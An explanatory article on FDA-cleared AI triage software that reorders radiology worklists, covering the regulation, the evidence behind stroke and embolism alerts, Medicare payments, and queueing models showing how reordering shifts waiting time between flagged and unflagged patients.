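# Computer-aided triage devices that reorder radiology worklists by suspected urgency

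## How a radiology reading queue works and where triage software enters it

Computer-aided triage devices analyse medical images shortly after a scan and flag those that may show an emergency, so that a doctor looks at them sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first in 2018, an alert for strokes caused by a blocked large brain artery, and created a device class based on it. Later products cover bleeding inside the skull, clots in the lungs, collapsed lungs and other conditions. Most of them work on the queue of scans waiting for radiologists, the doctors who interpret them, and how much they help depends heavily on how that queue already runs.

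### From scanner to report

A doctor in the emergency department, on a ward or in a clinic orders an examination, such as a head CT, and attaches a priority and a short reason. A technologist scans the patient, and the images go to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the hospital's image archive. The examination then appears in the worklist, the queue of finished examinations waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist eventually opens the case, reads it and dictates a report. In a teaching hospital, a resident, a doctor still training in the speciality, often writes the first version, and a senior radiologist checks it later. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) divide the path from order to follow-up into nine stages. Triage software enters at the sixth, the ordering of the worklist, just before interpretation.

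The usual measure is turnaround time, which runs from the end of the scan to the first report. It includes the wait in the worklist and the reading itself. Triage software is meant to shorten only the wait, which is often the longer part. At a Dallas hospital that had not yet installed such software, scans showing a lung clot waited 33.4 minutes and then took 26.5 minutes to read, according to Applied Radiology's *Worklist Prioritized by AI Reduces CT Report Turnaround and Wait Times*. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) timed 1,408 chest X-rays at a Hamburg university hospital. Turnaround averaged 80 minutes and ranged from one minute to more than 17 hours, although an experienced radiologist needs only a few minutes for the report. They attribute the remaining time to night shifts, shift changes, breaks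 and backlogs.

Researchers reconstruct these times from timestamps, which are not always reliable. In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) discarded 5,327 of 16,579 chest scans at the University of Chicago because the scan times, which staff had entered by hand, put the end of the scan after the report. Their data also give some idea of how mixed a queue is. The radiologists who read those chest scans handled 527,234 examinations of all kinds in a little over four years, and roughly three in every thousand were scans that showed a lung clot. During working hours, a new examination arrived about every two minutes.

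### Ordering the list without software

*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard radiology queue as first in, first out, with occasional interruptions, such as when a doctor asks for a particular scan to be read at once. Most hospitals also use an urgency label, which the referring doctor picks when ordering the scan, often from just two options, "stat" (immediately) and "routine". Priority also depends on the patient's location, and emergency department scans tend to go ahead of those from outpatient clinics. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) reported that radiologists at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, typically read stat examinations within an hour, while routine outpatient scans could take much longer.

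Radiologists also choose to read cases out of list order. *Discretionary Task Ordering*, an analysis of 2.4 million readings, found that they grouped similar cases and moved up the ones they expected to finish quickly, and that these deviations lowered their productivity. Pay can also affect the order. *As patients wait for imaging results WVU research links delays* (WVU Today, 2023) describes a West Virginia University study of radiologists who work from home, choose cases from a shared pool and earn a fee for each. The team found that these radiologists often took well-paid, low-effort cases ahead of higher-priority ones, though they did not neglect medically urgent cases.

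The priority labels sort cases poorly, partly because doctors mark so many orders urgent. In the West Virginia data, almost two-thirds of 2.1 million examinations from 62 hospitals were labeled stat. At the hospital studied in *Defining imaging priority categories decreases number of STAT orders*, doctors ordered 45% of all imaging and 92% of head CTs stat before a reform. VUMC News, published by Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported that up to 50% of inpatient cases were given the highest priority. When half the list is marked urgent, a radiologist cannot use the label to decide which case to read first. At Emory University in Atlanta, stat brain MRIs took longer than routine ones, averaging 23.4 hours against 15.5, according to Radiology Business' *RSNA 2017*.

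Some hospitals mark few requests as urgent. In *Assessment of Reason for Exam Imaging Reporting and Data System (RI-RADS)*, doctors had marked only 12% of 762 inpatient requests urgent. Frequent stat orders are also not necessarily inappropriate. *4192 Decreasing Inappropriate STAT Image Ordering* (Cui, Chung and colleagues, 2020) found that doctors at the University of Chicago ordered 51% of 3,345 body CTs stat, but reviewers judged only 6% of a first batch of 227 stat orders inappropriate.

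Better discipline in labeling would therefore solve only part of the problem, because doctors choose the label from symptoms before the scan, and symptoms are a weak guide to what the images will show. *Evaluating head CT referral quality and appropriateness in an Italian emergency department* covers 2,908 requests, and 92% of the scans had no urgent brain finding. Doctors can also label an urgent case as routine. Arbabshirani and colleagues describe an 88-year-old woman on a blood thinner whose mental state had changed over a week. Her doctor at first blamed a sedative, then ordered a routine outpatient head CT. The scan showed bleeding in the brain, but its label would have left it among the routine cases.

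Reordering a worklist by suspected urgency requires a person or software to look at the images before the radiologist does. In Japan, the technologist can do this. Under the national guidelines in *Overview of task shifting guidelines in Japan*, technologists promptly report findings that look dangerous and leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Triage software is an attempt to automate that early look.

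### What a triage device does with a scan

The device analyses a copy of the images. The originals go to the archive and the worklist as usual, while forwarding software sends the copy to a server in the hospital or to the cloud. One such product flags screening mammograms. According to its FDA summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, a program at the hospital forwards the images, and a cloud service analyses them and returns a small result file for the archive. Processing takes 3.35 minutes on average.

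The next step is to check whether the product can analyse the examination. A product for lung clots, for example, needs a contrast CT of the chest, taken on a compatible scanner with suitable settings. FDA rules require the manufacturer to list such requirements. Examinations that don't meet them are not analysed, so they get no flag, whatever they show. In Chicago, these included chest X-rays in the same queue.

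If the scan qualifies, the software computes a score. Geisinger built its own neural network to detect bleeding inside the skull and trained it on about 37,000 earlier head CTs, which the team had labelled from radiologists' reports. The program shrank each new scan to 24 slices of 256 by 256 pixels and processed it in about two seconds.

The score becomes a flag only if it passes a threshold, which someone has to choose. The Geisinger team accepted false alarms in 20% of the scans without bleeding, and at that setting the network caught 73% of the scans with bleeding. Baltruschat and colleagues tried different thresholds for collapsed lungs in a simulated X-ray queue. They caught 82% of the cases when they allowed 5% false alarms and 95% when they allowed 20%. But false alarms take up places at the front of the queue, and if almost everything is flagged as urgent, the sorting achieves nothing.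 The average turnaround was shortest at 5%. A device with a yes-or-no output also discards the score, so a barely suspicious scan gets the same flag as an unmistakable one.

Finally, the device sends a deliberately limited result. Under the FDA's regulation, as reprinted on the legal site FindLaw, a triage device notifies designated clinicians that a time-sensitive examination is ready for review. It does not point to a location in the original image or remove any case from the queue, and the ordinary reading process remains the default for every patient.

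### An alert, a flag or a new order

The software may send its result as an alert to a specialist's phone, such as a stroke doctor's. The specialist can then open the images and call in a team while the scan is still waiting for its report. Because the alert bypasses the radiology queue, the worklist may stay as it was.

The result may instead appear as a passive flag, either a mark beside the case or a pop-up on a side monitor. The case then keeps its place in the queue unless a radiologist notices the flag and acts on it. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reported that Savage and colleagues found no gain in reporting times from a triage system for bleeding inside the skull. They criticised the system's use of a pop-up outside the worklist and suspected that it had slowed readers down.

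The third possibility is automatic reordering. Geisinger's program changed a flagged scan from routine to stat, and in Chicago flagged scans went ahead of all the others. This is the only form in which the software itself moves other patients' examinations down the list. A radiologist may still finish the case already on the screen first, and one who picks from a pool may choose a different scan.

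The hospital chooses among the forms that the manufacturer offers and the local worklist system can accept. Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists’ CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times* describes a Dallas radiology department that used one commercial algorithm in three ways: as a pop-up on side monitors, as a mark in the reading list, and as a mark that also moved the case up. So two hospitals with the same product may be running quite different interventions, and a study of one may have little bearing on the other. Hospitals that buy several products have to make this choice for each one. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist with three tools, each with its own definition of urgent and its own place on the screen.

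### Four emergencies, and what a minute is worth

In a large vessel occlusion (LVO), a clot blocks a large brain artery, and brain tissue keeps dying until the artery reopens, so minutes matter. Doctors can often remove the clot through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy. Many of these patients arrive as suspected strokes, and doctors are already watching for their scans, so the phone alert to the treatment team may save more time than moving the scan up the reading queue.

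Intracranial haemorrhage (ICH), bleeding inside the skull, usually shows on a head CT without contrast. Nearly half of the deaths it causes occur within the first 24 hours, according to Arbabshirani and colleagues, and early diagnosis lets doctors reverse a blood thinner or operate. But some bleeds are slower. Another Geisinger patient, a 76-year-old man with weeks of headaches after a fall, had his flagged scan read in eight minutes. His doctors then kept him under observation and operated 12 days later.

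A pulmonary embolism (PE) is a clot in the arteries of the lung, found on a contrast CT of the chest. Prompt treatment with blood thinners improves the outlook. When doctors suspect a PE, the report usually takes minutes or hours. It can take far longer when the clot is found by chance on a scan done for another reason, such as cancer follow-up. El Rai and colleagues cite a group of cancer patients in whom the median time to diagnosis of such clots was 7,714 minutes, more than five days, before triage software was introduced. A device could shorten that delay by days, although each minute matters much less than in a stroke.

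A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air leaks into the space around the lung. The two radiologists who ranked eight chest X-ray findings for the Hamburg simulation put it first. A small leak may need only monitoring, but in tension pneumothorax, the most severe form, trapped air presses on the heart and the other lung, and the patient needs treatment at once.

### What the accuracy figures mean in a queue

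Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it leaves unflagged. The Chicago hospital used a PE product from the Israeli company Aidoc with a reported sensitivity of 90.6% and specificity of 89.9%, and 15% of its scans for suspected PE showed a clot. Applied to 1,000 such scans, those figures give:

| | Clot present | No clot | Total |
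|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 136 | 86 | 222 |
| Unflagged | 14 | 764 | 778 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 222 flagged scans, 136 show a clot. That share, 61%, is the positive predictive value, and it falls as the disease becomes rarer. The figure of 14 missed clots is uncertain because the sensitivity estimate comes from a limited test set. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 82.2% to 95.9%, which corresponds to between 6 and 27 missed clots.

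If the hospital reorders its list, the 136 patients whose clots the software flagged should have their scans read sooner, provided the queue is long enough that they would otherwise have waited. The 86 patients flagged in error move up with them. The other 778 may wait longer, including the 14 whose clots the software missed, and so may patients whose examinations it never analysed. The questions are how much time the flagged patients gain, whether that changes their treatment, how much longer the others wait, and whether anyone is harmed. If someone is, there is also the question of who is responsible, since the radiologist who signs the report may not have chosen the reading order.

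## The FDA device class and the tests a device must pass

### One stroke alert and the class built on it

In September 2017 Viz.ai asked the FDA to authorise ContaCT, software that checks CT angiograms for large vessel occlusions. A CT angiogram is a scan taken after an injection of dye that makes the arteries visible. When ContaCT detects a possible blockage, it sends a message to a stroke specialist's phone. The specialist can preview compressed images on the phone, but must open the full images on a diagnostic workstation before making any decision about care.

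US law puts every new kind of medical device in class III, the category with the most demanding review, whatever its risk. A company that thinks its device belongs in a lower class can file a De Novo request. Viz.ai did so for ContaCT, and the FDA placed it in class II on 13 February 2018. According to the FDA's news release, the decision also let makers of later triage products with the same intended use seek 510(k) clearance, a shorter route that requires showing substantial equivalence to a "predicate", a similar device already on the market. In January 2020 the FDA added the classification to federal regulations as 21 CFR 892.2080 (*Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software*, 2020).

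A decision about a single phone alert thus became the starting point for a whole class, including software that rearranges the reading queue.

### What the definition allows

The regulation defines a triage device by the notifications it sends, and sets three limits on what it may do.

The device is not allowed to point to a spot in the original image. ContaCT, for example, traces the large arteries of the brain and measures how far the dye has filled them. If the filled length is below a fixed threshold of 60 mm, the specialist gets an alert that includes neither the measurement nor an arrow.

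This limit separates triage from software that helps a doctor interpret the image. The FDA describes medical image analysers as directing a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may show something abnormal. Diagnostic software scores a suspicious finding that the user has picked out, and a fourth type of product combines detection and diagnosis. The distinction affects how much testing a company has to do. Viz.ai ran no reader study, in which doctors interpret scans with the software's help, because ContaCT produced no diagnostic output beyond the notification.

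A triage device's display can blur the distinction between prioritizing a scan and pointing out the abnormality. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes an FDA-cleared platform for lung clots at a large academic health system. When the platform detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a preview of the key slice, overlaid with a heat map of the suspicious region. The original image stays unmarked, but a radiologist who has seen the preview knows where to look.

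The device also "does not remove cases from a reading queue", so software in this class can't dismiss a scan as normal and spare the radiologist from reading it. This wording doesn't specify when each scan must be read, and moving a flagged case to the top pushes others down without removing them. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for the class covers software that "identifies or prioritizes" urgent imaging, which includes both alerts and reordered lists.

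Finally, the device has to work "in parallel with the standard of care", meaning that every scan still goes through the usual reading process. ContaCT literally works in parallel, because the software uses a copy of the scan and the radiologist doesn't wait for its result. "Parallel" is much harder to interpret when the software changes the list from which the radiologist reads. This requirement also bears on liability, since the radiologist must still read every scan.

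### The special controls

Class II devices must meet the general rules for all medical devices and the "special controls" written for their class. For triage software, the special controls cover testing and labelling.

The manufacturer must describe the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, its limitations and its effect on clinical practice. It must also fix its test protocol in advance, report how the software performs on its own and supply an analysis of what could go wrong. The test set needs enough cases from important subgroups, such as those defined by scanner, disease stage or associated disease, to estimate performance in each with a confidence interval.

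The device's labelling must state the intended patients and users, the training users need, the compatible scanners and settings, and the situations in which the device may fail. It must also include the test results, so a hospital can check before buying whether the device was tested on patients and machines like its own.

The most important requirement is evidence of "effective triage". The regulation's example is faster review of the prioritised images. It requires only "an appropriate measure to estimate the clinical effectiveness" and sets no minimum sensitivity, specificity or time saved, so the FDA has to decide case by case what counts as proof.

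### How Viz.ai tested ContaCT

The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a retrospective test on 300 CT angiograms from two US sites. All came from patients over 22 who had undergone a stroke assessment, and about half showed a large vessel occlusion (LVO), according to neuroradiologists. If they disagreed about a scan, another neuroradiologist gave an opinion and the majority decided.

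ContaCT flagged 87.8% of the scans with an LVO (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and left 89.6% of the others unflagged (83.7% to 93.9%). Both figures exceeded goals that Viz.ai had set in advance, which are blacked out in the public version of the summary.

In ordinary care, a radiologist who sees a blockage on a scan phones the specialist and notes the time of the call in the report. In the second part of the test, Viz.ai compared that time with when ContaCT sent its message. Only 85 of the 300 reports recorded a call. The comparison used the 44 of those 85 cases in which the scan showed an LVO and ContaCT had flagged it.

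| Minutes from scan to notification, 44 cases | Radiologist's call | ContaCT's message |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.72 | 7.32 |
| 95% confidence interval of the mean | 46.21 to 71.23 | 5.51 to 9.13 |
| Median | 51.50 | 5.60 |

The mean difference was 51.40 minutes. The message came first in 42 of the 44 cases, by as much as 206 minutes, and in the worst case it came 12.7 minutes after the call. (The summary gives the confidence interval of the difference as 36.32 to 58.72. The upper limit is identical to the radiologists' mean, so it is probably a copying error.)

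### What the 51 minutes mean

The test is decent evidence that software can recognise most large vessel occlusions (LVOs) on good scans, and do so before a radiologist phones about them. How much time this saves is less certain.

One problem is the missing reports. With about 150 LVOs in the set, a sensitivity of 87.8% implies roughly 130 true positives, so Viz.ai could time only about a third of them. The FDA acknowledged that this might bias the result, but reasoned that so large a difference would probably remain statistically significant if all the cases had times. That seems right, because even if the software had saved no time in the other 86 or so cases, the average over all true positives would still be about 17 minutes. But a hospital can't tell from the data whether the true average is closer to 17 minutes or 51. The 51-minute figure is too low if radiologists were more careful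 to record calls they had made promptly, and too high if the recorded calls were the slow ones.

The two measured times also end at different events. The radiologist's ends with a call telling a specialist that a colleague has seen a blockage, while ContaCT's ends when it sends a message about a suspected blockage, whether or not anyone reads it. The FDA called the two measures "directly analogous", which overstates their similarity. The specialist may also have learned of the patient before the recorded call, for example by seeing the blockage first in a hospital where the stroke team watches for the scan itself.

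Because half the scans in the test had an LVO, about nine in ten alerts were correct. If one in ten stroke scans showed an LVO, ContaCT would correctly flag 88 of 1,000 scans and wrongly flag 94, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity, so slightly more than half of the alerts would be false. The selection rules also allowed Viz.ai to leave out scans with metal artefacts, missing slices, poorly timed dye or slices thicker than 0.625 mm. A busy emergency department produces some scans like these, and a patient whose scan the software can't process gets no alert but isn't counted as a miss in the sensitivity figure.

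The largest gap in the evidence is between notifying a specialist sooner and helping the patient. Viz.ai measured neither the time to treatment nor how patients fared. To bridge the gap, the FDA cited published research, including an estimate by Meretoja and colleagues that each minute saved between the onset of a stroke and treatment gives the patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. By that estimate, the 51 minutes saved on notification would add about seven months only if treatment also began 51 minutes sooner. The specialist would have to see the message and act on it at once, with a team, a room and often an ambulance ready. According to figures the FDA quoted, the median time from the onset of the stroke to a reopened artery was 202 minutes for patients who went straight to a hospital that performs thrombectomy, and 311.5 minutes for those who first went elsewhere. Notification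 is one step in that sequence, and an earlier message doesn't lead to earlier treatment if something else is causing the delay. The FDA acknowledged that everything after the notification was up to the regional healthcare system.

The FDA could still reasonably authorise the software, because it had to judge whether the probable benefits of a low-risk alert outweighed its probable risks, and a retrospective test can support that judgement. But such a test can't show whether hospitals with the software treat strokes sooner. Finding that out requires a study in hospitals.

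### Does a missed case lose anything?

ContaCT missed about 12% of LVOs in the test. The FDA still judged the risk to be low because, according to the decision summary, the ordinary workflow continues when the device misses a case, "so there is no risk compared to standard of care for the patient". A false alarm takes a few moments of a specialist's time and, in the agency's view, doesn't affect the patient. By this reasoning, even a mediocre device would be worth having.

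This argument holds for a parallel alert as long as nobody treats the absence of an alert as good news. A patient whose blockage ContaCT missed keeps the same place in the worklist, and a radiologist opens the scan at the same time and makes the same phone call as without the software. But if the stroke team stops looking at scans until an alert arrives, a missed patient can end up worse off than before. In 2022 the FDA wrote to clinicians about how they were to use these stroke alerts.

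The argument fails for software that reorders a shared queue. Suppose one radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, spending ten minutes on each, and the third scan shows a brain bleed that the software misses. Without the software, the radiologist would open that scan after 20 minutes. If the software flags the fourth and fifth scans and moves them to the front, the radiologist opens it after 40 minutes, and each further flagged scan that arrives in the meantime adds another ten. Ordinary reading has continued, as the regulation requires, but the device has delayed this patient's read by at least 20 minutes. If one of the first two flags was a false alarm, ten of those minutes were spent on a scan that did not need priority.

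Patients whose scans the software never analyses are also delayed, since they share the radiologist. The length of the delays depends mostly on how busy the department is. Where there is no queue, the software doesn't change anyone's wait.

A hospital may still be right to reorder its worklist. If the flagged patients really are in more danger, moving them up can prevent more harm than it causes, which is why emergency departments don't treat people in order of arrival. Showing this requires evidence of both the benefits and the harms, and the claim of "no risk compared to standard of care" leaves out the harms.

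The FDA's 2020 order lists five risks of the class. One is that positive notifications "may result in deprioritization of review of images from other patients". Another is that failure to prioritise a scan with a positive finding may delay that patient's care, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that a missed case carries no risk. The 2018 decision summary for ContaCT had already listed both as "minor risks".

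All five have the same remedy, which is "certain" testing activities and "certain" labelling information from the special controls. Testing can help to some extent, since a more specific device raises fewer false alarms and so delays fewer other patients unnecessarily. The manufacturer can also use the label to warn the hospital. But the controls never mention the waiting times of unflagged patients, and their example of effective triage covers only prioritised images. A manufacturer could cover the other patients in its hazard analysis, or in its description of how the algorithm affects patient care, but the regulation doesn't require it to measure their waits. A company can therefore meet the standard by showing how much sooner the flagged scans are read, without timing the rest of the queue.

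### What later applicants have had to show

The class has grown quickly. DeviceClearance's *Product code QAS*, a third-party count, lists 87 clearances from 31 companies between 2018 and 2026 under the main FDA code for triage software. The FDA's own *TPLC* page, which counts clearances by manufacturer, covers only part of that period and totals 65, including 18 for Aidoc. Both totals can include the same product more than once, because a manufacturer may need a new clearance for a changed version. Viz.ai obtained one for its stroke alert in October 2022. The FDA has a separate code under the same regulation for software that prioritises images with suspected lesions.

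The FDA cleared these later devices through the 510(k) route, which requires a new product to be substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Accuracy is the most visible part of the evidence. In 2025, Thompson and colleagues, most of whom work at the FDA, counted eight cleared devices for pulmonary embolism, all with reported sensitivities and specificities above 80%. Diagnostic Imaging's *CMS Approves NTAP Reimbursement for CT-Based AI Triage Software for Obstructive Hydrocephalus* reports a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 95.3% for an Annalise.ai device that flags suspected obstructive hydrocephalus, a dangerous build-up of fluid in the brain.

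Evidence on time can be weaker than Viz.ai's. The mammography product takes an average of 3.35 minutes to process a scan, so a scan that a radiologist would have opened within three minutes can't benefit. This figure doesn't establish that any scan is read sooner. That depends on how long scans wait in a particular hospital and what the hospital does with the flag, and the manufacturer controls neither. Whatever its weaknesses, the ContaCT test compared the software with what radiologists had actually done, which a comparison of two products' processing times doesn't do.

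The FDA accepted the missed-case argument for a device that did not reorder the worklist, but the class it created also admits, through the 510(k) route, devices that feed the worklist directly. For example, Annalise.ai's hydrocephalus software passes its result to the hospital's imaging management system for worklist prioritisation or triage, according to AuntMinnie's *CMS approves head NCCT AI product for new technology add-on payments*. Regulators treat the two as one type of device because the software's analysis and output are much the same, although the effect on other patients is different.

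### One scan, many findings

Early triage devices each looked for one emergency, but in 2026 the FDA cleared several that check a single CT of the abdomen and pelvis for many. Aidoc's CARE Multi-Triage CT Body has 14 cleared uses, 11 of which the FDA added early in the year (Hall, 2026, *CT Triage Software Garners NTAP Reimbursement from CMS for Inpatient Medicare Beneficiaries*). In September the FDA cleared a product from a2z Radiology AI for ten findings, including appendicitis, injuries to the liver, spleen and kidneys, and stones in the ureter, the tube that drains the kidney (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). In November it cleared another a2z product for nine more, including a perforated bowel, pelvic fractures and large aortic aneurysms (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic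 CT*).

There is a good case for these products. A doctor who orders an abdominal CT often doesn't know what is wrong, and a device that looks only for appendicitis would not move a scan showing a perforated bowel up the worklist. Michael Moritz, a2z's chief medical information officer, pointed out that a CT ordered as routine can turn out to need urgent attention.

False alarms add up when software checks each scan for several findings. Aidoc reports a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98% for its 11 newer uses. At 98% specificity, a check for one finding flags two in every hundred clean scans. If software checked for 11 findings, each with 98% specificity and independent errors, about 80% of clean scans (0.98^11) would stay unflagged, and the other one in five would go to the front of the queue. The real share of clean scans flagged is probably lower, because the errors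 are unlikely to be independent. A poor scan, for example, may cause false alarms for several findings at once. Even so, a buyer needs the false-alarm rate per scan, which a mean over separate findings doesn't give.

Even when its alerts are correct, a device that flags more conditions marks a larger share of the list as urgent. Hospitals already have this problem with "stat" orders. A perforated bowel usually needs a surgeon within hours, while many ureteral stones pass without treatment. If both go to the top of the list in order of arrival, the hospital still has to sort the flagged cases by urgency.

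### The attempt to drop premarket review

In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA, on behalf of the radiology software company Harrison.ai, to exempt many software products for triage, detection and diagnosis from 510(k) review. The agency published the petition for comment in December as *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025). Under the proposal, a manufacturer that already held a 510(k) clearance for one type of device could have sold further devices of that type without a new clearance, provided it met certain conditions, including a plan for monitoring them after sale. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the petitioners argued that the American process is burdensome and suits fast-changing AI badly compared with Europe's, so companies often offer US hospitals only a narrow part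 of what their products can do.

The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. It had received more than 45 comments, and Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that it would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones, even though prospective clinical trials of such software were still scarce.

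The FDA's strongest evidence came from its own files. It reviewed every 510(k) it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis, and found that it had put all of them on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many came from companies that already had an authorised product, so getting one device cleared evidently doesn't ensure that a company will test the next one properly. The FDA added that a test designed for one triage use may not suit another, because the workflow changes, as do the appropriate data and reference standard.

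The petition had also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a device's performance declined. The FDA disagreed, because a patient's true diagnosis may not be known until after an error has caused harm. A decline is even harder to notice in a triage device, because a radiologist who finds a bleed on an unflagged scan can tell that the software missed it, but not how much earlier the scan would have come up without the reordering.

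The refusal covers only the blanket exemption. The FDA pointed manufacturers to predetermined change control plans, in which a company agrees with the agency on specific future changes and can then make them without a new submission. The agency also argued that it had no legal power to grant the petition, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

### Medicare's extra payments

FDA clearance lets a company sell a device but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. Medicare normally pays a hospital one fixed amount for an inpatient stay, whatever software the hospital used. However, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) grants a temporary add-on payment for some new technologies, and has done so several times for triage software.

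ContaCT was the first of these devices to qualify for a new technology add-on payment (NTAP) from CMS. The American College of Radiology's summary, *CMS Releases Inpatient Final Rule*, gives the maximum as $1,040 per case for fiscal year 2021. Up to that maximum, the hospital received 65% of the technology's cost or 65% of the amount by which the cost of the stay exceeded its normal payment, whichever was less. A competing stroke alert from the French company Avicenna also qualified, according to AuntMinnie's *Avicenna wins NTAP award for stroke*. For 2025, CMS set a payment of $241.39 for Annalise.ai's hydrocephalus software. For 2027, it approved up to $137.53 for Aidoc's multi-finding product, starting on 1 October 2026.

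*FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* describes the Aidoc figure as 65% of the technology's average cost, which implies a cost of about $212 per case. Such figures are uncertain because hospitals usually buy this software by subscription, so the cost per case depends on how many patients they use it for. CMS has said that it is still working out how to calculate that cost.

Aidoc applied for the add-on payment through an alternative pathway for products with the FDA's Breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up promising devices for serious conditions. Applicants on that pathway didn't have to show that their product substantially improves care, so the payment doesn't establish whether Aidoc's software helps patients. CMS has repealed the pathway, starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, because it was concerned about how little it could evaluate. From then on, companies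 seeking the add-on payment for a triage device will have to show a substantial clinical improvement over existing technology, which is more than the FDA requires for clearance.

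## Queueing models of who gains time and who waits longer

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate how much sooner a radiologist reads the flagged cases and how much longer the other patients wait. A test on stored scans can't measure either, because it involves no queue. Researchers at the FDA have built a queueing model of triage devices and released it as free software called QuCAD. The simplest version takes only a few lines of algebra and accounts for much of what the larger simulations have found.

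### One radiologist and one list

The 2023 paper by Thompson and colleagues starts with one radiologist who reads a single list in order of arrival. Scans arrive at random, at a constant average rate. Reading times follow an exponential distribution with mean S, which is the same for scans with and without the disease. Under this distribution, short readings are common and long ones rare, and the expected time left in a reading does not depend on how long it has already lasted. That last property is unrealistic, but it simplifies the algebra.

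Traffic intensity, r, is the arriving workload as a fraction of what the radiologist can read. If a scan arrives every 12.5 minutes on average and takes 10 minutes to read, r is 10/12.5, or 0.8, and the radiologist is busy 80% of the time.

To find the average wait, count the unfinished cases, including the one on the screen. Over a long period, the count must rise from two to three as often as it falls from three to two, and the same goes for every other step. Rises happen at the arrival rate and falls at the reading rate, so each count is r times as common as the count below it. At r = 0.8 there are no cases 20% of the time, one case 16% of the time, two cases 12.8% of the time, and so on. The average count is r/(1 − r), which comes to 4. A new scan therefore finds four cases ahead of it on average, each needing another S minutes, and its mean wait is

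S × r/(1 − r) = 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40 minutes.

Scans wait 40 minutes even though the radiologist is idle a fifth of the time, because random arrivals bunch together and the radiologist can't use the idle minutes before a rush to get ahead of it. The wait also grows much faster than the workload, from 10 minutes at r = 0.5 to 190 minutes at r = 0.95.

### Moving the flagged cases to the front

Now suppose that software flags some of the scans and the radiologist reads those first. Let f be the flagged traffic, the part of r that comes from flagged cases. Thompson and colleagues assume that the radiologist drops an unflagged case the moment a flagged one arrives and returns to it afterwards. Unflagged cases then never hold up a flagged one, so the flagged cases wait as if nobody else were on the list:

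S × f/(1 − f).

An unflagged case still finds r/(1 − r) cases ahead of it on average, and the radiologist has to read all of them first. Together with its own reading, that makes S/(1 − r) minutes of work, or 50 minutes in the example. But new flagged cases keep arriving during those 50 minutes and go in front. Each minute of reading brings in f minutes of flagged work on average, those f minutes bring in another f², and so on. The series 1 + f + f² + … adds up to 1/(1 − f), so the radiologist finishes the unflagged case after S/((1 − f)(1 − r)) minutes. Subtracting the time spent reading it gives its wait:

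S/((1 − f)(1 − r)) − S.

Take a disease that 10% of the scans show, and software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Out of 1,000 scans, it flags 90 of the 100 with the disease and 90 of the 900 without it. That is 18% of the list, so f is 0.18 × 0.8, or 0.144. Times are in minutes, with S = 10 and r = 0.8:

| Group | Patients | Wait without software | Wait with software | Change per patient | Change for the group |
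|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged | 90 | 40 | 1.7 | −38.3 | −3,449 |
| Not diseased, flagged | 90 | 40 | 1.7 | −38.3 | −3,449 |
| Diseased, missed | 10 | 40 | 48.4 | +8.4 | +84 |
| Not diseased, unflagged | 810 | 40 | 48.4 | +8.4 | +6,813 |

The 100 patients with the disease now wait 6.4 minutes on average, 33.6 minutes less than before. That average includes the ten patients the device missed, who each wait 8.4 minutes longer than before.

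How much anyone gains or loses depends heavily on how busy the radiologist is. With the same software and the same disease, the waits in minutes are:

| Traffic intensity | Everyone, without software | Flagged | Unflagged | Average gain for the diseased | Loss for a missed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 1.7 | 48.4 | 33.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 2.1 | 231 | 165 | 41 |

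At all three loads, patients with the disease gain on average four times as much time as a missed case loses. That ratio depends on the software's accuracy and the prevalence of the disease, while the load determines how large the gain and loss are. The software makes little difference to anyone in a quiet department, but in an overloaded one it saves most patients with the disease a great deal of time and makes the ones it misses wait much longer.

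The figures for r = 0.95 need some caution because they are long-run averages under constant load, and at 0.95 a list takes days to get near its average. A department that is this busy for only one afternoon will have shorter waits, so the software can save less time.

### Where the saved minutes come from

The last column of the first table adds up to zero, apart from rounding. Together, the 180 flagged patients wait about 6,900 fewer minutes and the 820 unflagged patients wait about 6,900 more, so the average wait over all 1,000 is still 40 minutes.

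Reordering the worklist moves waiting time from some patients to others without changing the average wait. The software changes only the order in which the radiologist reads the scans. The radiologist works at the same speed and is never idle while a scan is waiting, so the average number of unfinished cases is the same in any order. By Little's law, that number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time from arrival to completion. The arrival rate doesn't change either, so the average time stays the same.

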